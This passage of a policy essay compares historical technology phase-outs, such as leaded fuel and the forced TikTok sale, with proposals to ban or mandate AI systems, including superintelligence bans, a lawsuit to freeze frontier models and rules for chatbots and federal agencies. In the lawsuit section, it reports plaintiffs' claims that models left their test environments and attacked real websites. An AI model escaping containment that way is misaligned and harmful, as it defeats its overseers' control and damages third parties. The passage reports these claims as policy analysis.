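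In October 1985 EPA agreed to study farm engines before making a final decision on a ban. Two months later Congress made the study compulsory and told EPA to report if the average lead content fell below 0.2 grams, twice the new limit. The average could exceed the limit because refiners that cut lead early in 1985 earned credits, which they or other refiners could use in 1986 and 1987. EPA expected the credits to keep leaded petrol at 0.2 to 0.3 grams. The credits were meant to lower refiners' costs, but they also gave farmers two more years of protection.

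EPA never imposed the 1988 ban. In 1990 Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from the end of 1995, close to the agency's original proposal, but exempted aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats. The ban itself removed little lead, because leaded fuel was only 0.6% of petrol sales in 1995 and the lead used in petrol had already fallen from about 200,000 tons a year in 1973 to less than 2,000 (EPA 1996). All but one of the refiners that made leaded petrol in 1995 stopped before the deadline.

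The farm exemption had no end date, but the number of old tractors could only fall because Congress also restricted new engines. U.S. Code's *Prohibition on production of engines requiring leaded gasoline* (2013) orders EPA to forbid any road or nonroad engine made after model year 1992 that needs leaded petrol. Owners of old engines could also try unleaded petrol, with a substitute additive for heavy loads.

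Pilots could not switch fuels freely, because they may burn only fuel that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved for their aircraft. Many small piston aircraft still use a leaded fuel called 100LL. In 2023, 27 years after the ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles, EPA found that lead emissions from these aircraft contribute to dangerous air pollution. A 2024 law directed the FAA to work with the industry on a safe switch to unleaded fuel by 2030.

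The FAA's plan sets a goal of replacing leaded aviation fuel by 2030, or by 2032 in Alaska. *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, from the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, reports that a departing FAA official hinted in July 2026 that it could take longer. Three fuels are candidates to replace the leaded fuel, 100LL, and all of them would require at least some paperwork and new labels on the aircraft. Some engines may need new pistons, and a few aircraft may need new engines. Only 212 airports sell any unleaded alternative.

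Airports that have accepted federal grants must keep selling leaded fuel until safe alternatives for the whole fleet are widely and locally available (FAA (2026)). The rule protects pilots from being stranded, but much like the 85% test for television, it keeps the old technology in use until a condition is met, and no airport or fuel company has a duty to meet it. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complained that the draft plan ignored the effects of any delay beyond 2030. If the switch finishes in 2030, the exemption will have lasted 34 years.

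### TikTok and a date the president paused

TikTok is a video app that belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold its American operation. The government argued that China could collect data on 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what they saw.

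The law gave TikTok's owner 270 days to sell the app. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the government did not contest that a sale in that time was commercially infeasible. Without an extension, the law therefore amounted to a ban.

Congress put the obligation on a few large companies and set a heavy penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) describes a fine of up to $5,000 for each user who reached TikTok through a company's violation. For all 170 million users, the maximum would be $850 billion. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only by certifying to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress towards it and binding agreements to complete it.

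The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January. TikTok blocked its American users the next evening and began restoring service on the 19th, but Apple and Google clearly took the threat of penalties seriously and kept the app out of their stores.

On 20 January the new president, Donald Trump, told the attorney general not to enforce the law. He complained in the White House's *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* that the deadline fell one day before he took office. He did not use the law's 90-day extension or certify any progress. Four more orders followed, listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025).

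| Order signed | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The app stores still faced legal risk during the pause, because the government has five years to sue over a violation and a later administration could do so. Attorney General Pamela Bondi therefore wrote to the companies in April 2025 to tell them that they had broken no law (Department of Justice, *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, 2025). She also "irrevocably" gave up any claims against Apple and Google, a promise she did not include in the letters to Amazon and Microsoft. The September order added that the department would never penalise anyone for conduct before or during the pause.

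It was hard for anyone else to challenge the pause, because only the attorney general can enforce the law and a court would hear a lawsuit only from someone the pause had injured.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last pause ran out (Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026)). It was 368 days late, a delay equal to 136% of the lead time. Even with the extension the law allowed, the deadline would have been 19 April 2025 at the latest. ByteDance kept nearly 20% of the new company and licenses the recommendation algorithm to it, although the law bars the two companies from cooperating on operating such an algorithm. The law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump decided that this one did because the new company would retrain and control the algorithm. That reading is debatable, so the mandate may have been weakened as well as delayed.

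TikTok's American business sold for about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year. ByteDance's stake and its hold on the algorithm may explain some of the low price. A seller with a legal deadline also bargains from a weak position, as Vattenfall did when it had to offer its electricity allowances to two buyers. A forced sale costs the treasury nothing, because the buyers pay the owner, but the owner may get much less than the business is worth.

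The deadline had some effect. Trump had first ordered a sale of TikTok in 2020, and talks on a lighter agreement in 2021 and 2022 had failed. The sale came 21 months after Congress passed the law, and short pauses probably kept some pressure on ByteDance.

The TikTok deadline did not hold, even though Apple and Google could remove the app in a day, and did. This is evidence against the idea that a deadline holds when people can comply just by stopping. It fits the idea that governments hesitate when enforcement would hurt many people at once, since Trump said he wanted to avoid an abrupt shutdown of a service with 170 million users.

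In 2015 the transport secretary said he had to enforce the train deadline unless Congress acted, so the railways needed a new law, and Congress could attach conditions to the extra time. In the 2025 case, the president paused enforcement himself, and the conditions Congress had already written for an extension never applied. Strict conditions for extra time work only if the government would otherwise enforce the deadline.

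### How far nine cases can go

The nine mandates all have clear dates and good records, so they probably over-represent large, controversial rules compared with quiet ones that worked. Five of the nine are American, and Congress, the courts, an agency or a new president can change an American deadline. Nine cases are also too few to separate the causes, because five explanations that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways.

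It is also hard to say what would have happened without a deadline. Leaded petrol had nearly disappeared from American roads before the 1996 ban, so that deadline was very likely to be met. But much of the decline came from earlier rules, including emission standards that led carmakers to fit catalytic converters, which lead damages. The television deadline probably did speed up the switch, because viewers were replacing their old sets slowly, and the railways had even less reason to act on their own.

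Larger reviews help only a little with these problems, because few studies compare policy instruments. Trencher and colleagues found that slightly more than half of the publications they collected describe the instruments involved, and that regulations and bans are the most common throughout the five decades. They conclude that no single approach suits every phase-out. *Coal transitions—part 1* (2021), a systematic review of local and national coal closures, found that the evidence on even this one industry is scattered across separate research fields.

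Kerr and Winskel's review comes closest in aim to a comparison of deadlines. It most clearly recommends a long notice period, so that owners do not have to scrap working equipment. The nine cases only partly support this. The reactors had more than eleven years and closed nearly on time, while the textbooks had 17 months and failed. But Claude's users almost met a six-month deadline, and California gave up two years before its own. Long notice seems to help most when owners need time to wear out what they have, and less when the technology might never become available.

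The review also describes a mandate that did not set one deadline for everyone. Efficient "condensing" boilers sold well in the Netherlands after subsidies and public research, but few British households bought them, so the British government required them whenever a household replaced its boiler. Households had to switch only when they were buying a boiler anyway, and the disruption was minor.

*Have we been here before?* (Kerr and Winskel, 2022) warns that reasoning from similar cases tends to be partial and anecdotal and can mislead. One way to reduce this risk is to compare cases at the same stage. *Phases of fossil fuel decline* finds that the main danger shifts as an industry shrinks. At first the danger is that nothing changes, as with coal in South Africa. Later it is a backlash from companies and workers, as in the United States, and finally despondency in the regions left behind,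 as in the Netherlands.

If that applies outside coal, the nine mandates faced different problems. Most television viewers had moved to cable by the time of the switch, so the remaining difficulty was reaching the last few million homes. California's carmakers had not begun to move away from petrol in 1990. Advice that suited one of these two mandates could easily have been wrong for the other.

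## Proposals to require or prohibit particular AI systems

Most of the nine mandates concerned machines or substances that people had to build, install or scrap. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it, so a deadline for adopting or retiring one works differently.

### How a model differs from a machine

Most people use hosted models, whose weights stay on the developer's computers while customers send requests over the internet. The developer can cut everybody off within a day, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A downloaded copy runs without the developer and is easy to copy, so no government can recall it. It also doesn't disappear over time, as refrigerant does when it leaks from an old fridge, so people stop using it only when they prefer something newer.

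A rule that names a particular AI model usually goes out of date soon, because developers replace their models within a year or two. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) recounts that in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The laboratories did not pause, and a rule that still used GPT-4 as its limit would now cover nearly every leading model. If developers release a new generation every 15 months, the 7.2 years that American railways had to install automatic braking would span almost six generations.

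Owners of boilers and reactors need long notice so that they can use their equipment until it wears out. Customers of a hosted model have no such equipment, but they need time to test a replacement, change contracts and retrain staff, which took the Pentagon about seven months for Claude. Deadlines for hosted models can therefore probably be much shorter than those for boilers and reactors, as long as a replacement exists.

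### Where the proposals stand

The table covers nine proposals and rules as of early December 2026. For a rule that requires something, the "substitute" column gives what people would otherwise use.

| Proposal or rule | Object | Date | Substitute | Who pays | Exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to ban superintelligence, 2025 | Developing AI that far outperforms people | None | Today's AI | Not stated | None | None |
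| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI development | None | Today's AI | Not stated | Less advanced AI | Closure of the company, up to 20 years in prison |
| Lawsuit against five developers, 2026 | New frontier models | When a judge orders it | Models already on sale | The companies | Developers not sued | Contempt of court |
| Florida's motion against OpenAI, 2026 | ChatGPT for minors, new models without independent guardrails | When a judge orders it | Other chatbots | OpenAI | Other companies | Contempt of court |
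| California's companion chatbot law | Chatbots that imitate a friend or partner | 1 January 2026 | Safer versions of the same product | Companies | Customer-service bots, some games | Damages of at least $1,000 a violation |
| School bans, New York and Los Angeles | Pupils' use of generative AI | Announced September 2026 | Teachers, ordinary software | School districts | New York's high schools | None reported |
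| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Weapons that attack without human control | UN target of 2026 | Weapons under human control | Governments | Not agreed | Not agreed |
| Automatic emergency braking, US | New cars and light trucks | September 2029, perhaps 2031 | Weaker systems already in cars | Carmakers, then buyers | Heavier vehicles, an extra year for small makers | Recalls and fines |
| US budget office rule | High-impact AI in federal agencies | 3 April 2026 | Staff working without AI | Agencies | Waivers, small pilots, national security systems | The agency must stop using it |

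### Bans on systems that do not exist yet

In October 2025, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and political strategist Steve Bannon backed a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

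Like the 85% test for television, the statement makes a rule depend on a condition, but the default is reversed. Analogue broadcasts continued while viewers were not ready, whereas the ban would stay in force while developers could not show their systems were safe. Developers would therefore have no reason to delay meeting the condition. The television test set a number, but the statement does not define scientific consensus or say who would judge it, so a government would have to do both.

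In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that went further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that someone could easily modify to match human abilities also counts. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution.

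The ban's effect depends heavily on whether "human" means an average person or the best expert in each field. If it means an average person, some models now on sale probably qualify, and the government would have to withdraw products many people use every day. If it means the best experts, the ban would mostly cover systems nobody has built, and nobody would lose a service when it began. The TikTok case suggests the narrower version would be much easier to enforce. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban "precursor" traits such as the capacity to deceive people, which a strict regulator could find in ordinary chatbots.

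The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department existed and had written safety rules. Even an established regulator can take years to write the rules Congress requires. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets car safety standards, to issue 22 rules. By 2022 it had finished six, all of them late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). A pause tied to a new department's rules could last for many years, or Congress could lose patience and end it without any rules. A backstop date would limit that risk, though some supporters may want a long pause.

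The bill had no number when its sponsors presented it. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, but the sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States must win, so he would probably veto it.

An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. Inspectors can see a building site from the road, so construction is easier to inspect than what a company is training inside an existing building. However, the moratorium would continue indefinitely if Congress deadlocked over that law.

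### The lawsuit against frontier developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The case rests on California's law against unfair competition. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a report by a small website that reviewed the complaint, lists five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful:

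- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses people in general ability
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their makers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. They cite incidents in which models left their test environments and attacked real websites, and they quote the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes very badly. California lets private parties sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, which is probably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. No judge had ruled by mid-November.

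Like the June order against Anthropic's models, an injunction would have the advantage that only a few companies would have to act. It would disrupt customers less, because they could keep using the models already on sale. The older cases therefore suggest that a freeze on new models should be easier to maintain than a withdrawal of existing ones. But the companies would appeal, and their rivals, including foreign ones, could carry on. An injunction would also take effect with no lead time and probably no compensation.

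Other plaintiffs are asking courts for similar limits. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking to prohibit self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they share human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It is unclear whether Florida's lawsuit caused the pause.

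Competitors that voluntarily agree to pause development may break competition law even if the public benefits. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A government order avoids this problem and keeps cautious companies from losing ground to bolder ones. Some chief executives of the companies being sued have said they support slower development, so a few producers might welcome a rule that bound everyone, much as DuPont came to accept limits on CFCs. But a large part of DuPont's reason was that it had a replacement product to sell, and the AI companies have no obvious equivalent.

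### Chatbots, children and schools

Florida also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. The state alleges that the product offers guidance on self-harm and addicts young users. California's Senate Bill 243 regulates companion chatbots without banning them. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

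The duties towards minors apply only when the company knows the user's age, which gives it a reason not to find out. Age checks would solve this, but adults would have to prove their age too, and many would object. A ban on minors has the same difficulty. Substitutes also matter more here than in most of the older cases, because a teenager who loses access to one chatbot can open another within a minute, possibly one with fewer safeguards. A ban on one company's product may therefore do little. A rule covering every chatbot of a certain kind would work better, as would pressure on app stores, which the European Commission is already pressing over nudification apps.

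In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI (tools that write text or make images), according to Education Week. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all pupils. These bans are nearly the reverse of South Korea's textbook mandate. Schools need no new equipment to comply and nobody has lost an investment on the Korean scale, so the bans should be easy to introduce and keep formally in place. Enforcement will be weak outside school, because a school can block a website on its own network but not on a pupil's phone at home.

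The Korean ministry made its textbooks compulsory everywhere, so it had no similar schools without them for comparison. American districts that impose temporary bans could avoid that mistake by setting a review date and letting a few schools try approved tools in the meantime. Otherwise a ban can last for years because nobody has evidence for ending it.

### Autonomous weapons

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets without human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. No such treaty is in force.

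Autonomous weapons have a substitute, because the same weapon can wait for a person to approve each attack. This also makes a ban hard to verify. Two drones can look identical and differ only in software, and an army could remove the approval step with an update in the middle of a war. Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 production by sampling the air, but that method can't detect a software change. Waiting for approval also slows an army's attacks, so each side has a reason to cheat if it expects the other to.

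The Montreal Protocol started with a modest cut and an easy way to tighten it. A treaty on weapons could similarly begin by restricting the uses that armies need least, such as having machines target people in cities, and add others at regular reviews. It could also require armies to record who approved each attack, which would let investigators check some cases afterwards. Neither measure would stop a government that had decided to break the treaty.

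### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects a car or pedestrian ahead and brakes if the driver does not. In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring it on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving that deadline to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032 (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The change is not final, as the public has 60 days from official publication to comment, so 2029 is still the legal deadline. The proposal would lengthen the original lead time by more than a third.

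Carmakers have already met an easier target. In 2016, 20 of them promised to fit automatic braking to at least 95% of their vehicles, lighter models by 2023 and heavier ones by 2026. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that all 20 have done so. IIHS, which insurers fund, arranged the pledge with NHTSA. The pledge set a much lower standard than the federal rule, so its success is not good evidence that voluntary promises work better than mandates. A car could qualify for the pledge by cutting its speed by 5 miles an hour in tests at 12 and 25 miles an hour. The federal rule requires cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds up to 62 miles an hour, and to detect pedestrians in the dark. Stopping distance rises roughly with the square of speed, so a car needs about six times as much room to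 stop from 62 as from 25, and its software has to recognise the obstacle from correspondingly farther away.

NHTSA justified the delay by citing its tests of 2025 models, which could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. Its administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which use the same kind of braking.

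The test results are a reasonable reason to postpone the hardest requirements, as with the electric cars that California expected too early, but a weaker reason to postpone all of them. NHTSA could keep the 2029 deadline for tests in daylight and at moderate speeds, and postpone only the high-speed and night-time tests. Drivers would then get part of the benefit two years sooner, and slower companies would have a definite, nearer date to meet.

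### Safeguards or a shutdown

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees American federal agencies for the president, issued a memo on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone gets a benefit. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to test these systems, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who use them and give people a way to appeal. An agency that could not meet these requirements for a system had to stop using it. An earlier memo from the Biden administration had set similar requirements with a deadline of 1 December 2024, so the new memo in effect gave agencies another 16 months.

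This rule is stronger than a duty to add safeguards because it requires shutdown by default, so an agency that does nothing is in breach from the first day. It is also easy to obey, since most agencies could go back to doing the work by hand, at least for a while. Its main weakness is that each agency judges its own systems. An official who likes a tool can argue that it is not a main basis for decisions because a caseworker signs each one, even if the caseworker almost always agrees with the tool. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct important work. Pentagon units that wanted to keep Claude, by contrast, needed approval from an official outside the unit. Having an outside reviewer decide waivers and the "main basis" question would probably help more than setting an earlier deadline.

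### An invented order for benefit offices

Suppose a country has 400 benefit offices, 100 of them rural. Caseworkers use a hosted model called Clerk 4, which reads applications and recommends a decision. Auditors find that it wrongly recommends refusing benefits to many disabled people, and on 1 January 2027 parliament orders its removal by 1 July 2028.

A replacement model and staff training together cost €100,000 for an urban office and €200,000 for a rural one, because rural offices have poor internet connections and have to hire cover when staff attend courses. The total for 300 urban and 100 rural offices is €50 million. An office handles 1,000 claims a month with a working model and 600 without one.

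The first draft of the order requires offices to stop using Clerk 4 by the deadline. Parliament provides €20 million, which the ministry divides in proportion to costs, so every office gets 40% of its costs. Rural offices are exempt until a suitable replacement is available. An office that misses the deadline loses its whole budget.

In March 2028 the supplier retires Clerk 4 and moves every customer to Clerk 5. The order does not cover Clerk 5, so all 400 offices now formally comply, but nobody has checked whether the new model has the same fault.

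If the supplier had kept Clerk 4 on sale, the order would have failed in another way. Suppose 120 urban offices had covered the missing 60% from their own budgets and the other 180 had not. Enforcing the deadline would delay 180 × 400, or 72,000, claims a month. Taking away the offices' budgets would delay even more claims, so nobody would believe the threat to do so, and the minister would postpone the date. The rural offices would still lack a suitable replacement, which no one has a duty to provide.

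A better draft keeps the same deadline and changes almost everything else.

| Part of the order | Better draft | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Clerk 4, any later version that has not passed a published error test, and any other software that sends claims to either | Claude inside contractors' tools |
| First month | A caseworker must decide every refusal afresh, without seeing the recommendation | None |
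| Trial | Ten offices, four of them rural, try the replacement in months 3 to 6 | South Korean textbooks |
| Money | €55 million in the same law, including a €5 million reserve | Rural carriers |
| Milestones | 100 offices finished by month 9, 200 by month 12, 300 by month 15 | Train braking |
| Shutdown | The supplier closes all accounts on 1 July 2028 | The June order to Anthropic |
| Rural offices | Up to 20 may apply for six more months to install a replacement | Leaded fuel for farms and aircraft |

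The extension for rural offices applies only to adopting the replacement. Every office must still stop using Clerk 4 on the same day, so the extension does not prolong the harm that led to the order. The 20 late offices would fall behind by 20 × 400, or 8,000, claims a month. If a temporary caseworker handles 100 claims a month, 80 of them working from a central office can close the gap. At €4,000 a month each, they would cost €1.92 million over six months, which the reserve covers. The deadline is now credible because the offices know the ministry can enforce it without leaving people unpaid.

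If parliament can find only €20 million in the first year, it should use the money to pay for all 100 rural offices in full, since they need the longest to prepare, and leave the urban ones for the second year. Dividing the money among all 400 offices would probably leave most of them with unfinished work, as it did for the American carriers.

The better draft could still fail if the ministry's error test measures the wrong thing or if no replacement passes it. If none passes, the ministry would know by month 6 and would have a year to hire and train caseworkers. The model's wrong recommendations also remain in people's files after it is gone, so the order should make the ministry recheck the claims that offices refused while using it, which could cost more than the new software.

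### Is AI too fast, too easy to copy or too international?

One objection to these lessons is that AI changes too quickly for any rule to keep up. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, gives the example of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Analysts expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of about 28% a year, it would drop below $100 million within about 16 months. After that, a model could pass the computing threshold and still fall outside the bill because it cost too little to train. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the cost threshold.

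The drafters could have avoided much of this. If the bill had covered models that met either condition, falling prices would not have exempted models above the computing threshold. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold, but that clause was removed under political pressure. A rule can also describe what a system does and let a regulator update the technical details, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol do through adjustments. The objection is still partly right, because measuring what a model can do is harder than counting tonnes of gas, and a regulator needs skilled staff to do it. NHTSA had 790 employees at its peak in 2024 and 554 in January 2026. Not all AI improves quickly, though, and regulators expected car braking systems to improve faster than they did.

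The objection about copying is stronger. A ban cannot remove weights that people have already downloaded, and 18 months' notice gives everyone 18 months to save a copy. The leftover American stock of methyl bromide shrank every year as growers used it, but using a file does not use it up. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous model from spreading therefore has to act before the developer publishes it. After publication, the law can still bar companies from selling services built on the model, and bar public offices and schools from using it. Most people will not run a model themselves if they can easily get another one, and a rule like the one for benefit offices does not need to reach every copy. Removing a model from shops and offices achieves little against weapons or malicious hacking, because a few determined users are enough to do great harm.

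The third objection is that AI is too international for one country's deadline to matter. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. This objection is weak when applied to rules about how AI is used. A country can decide what its schools, benefit offices and new cars contain regardless of what other countries do, and a foreign carmaker that wants to sell there has to comply.

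The objection to acting alone has more force against bans on development, because companies and researchers can move, and a country that stops while others continue may fall behind without making anyone safer. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by barring trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and governments could in principle restrict exports of advanced chips in the same way. The Sanders–Casar bill would make export controls and international agreements part of American policy. But a country that kept making CFCs gained little, while a country that builds superintelligence alone may expect an enormous advantage. That makes cheating more attractive and trust more important, so inspections would have to come early. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which is a smaller first step than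 a ban and would show whether either side accepts inspections.
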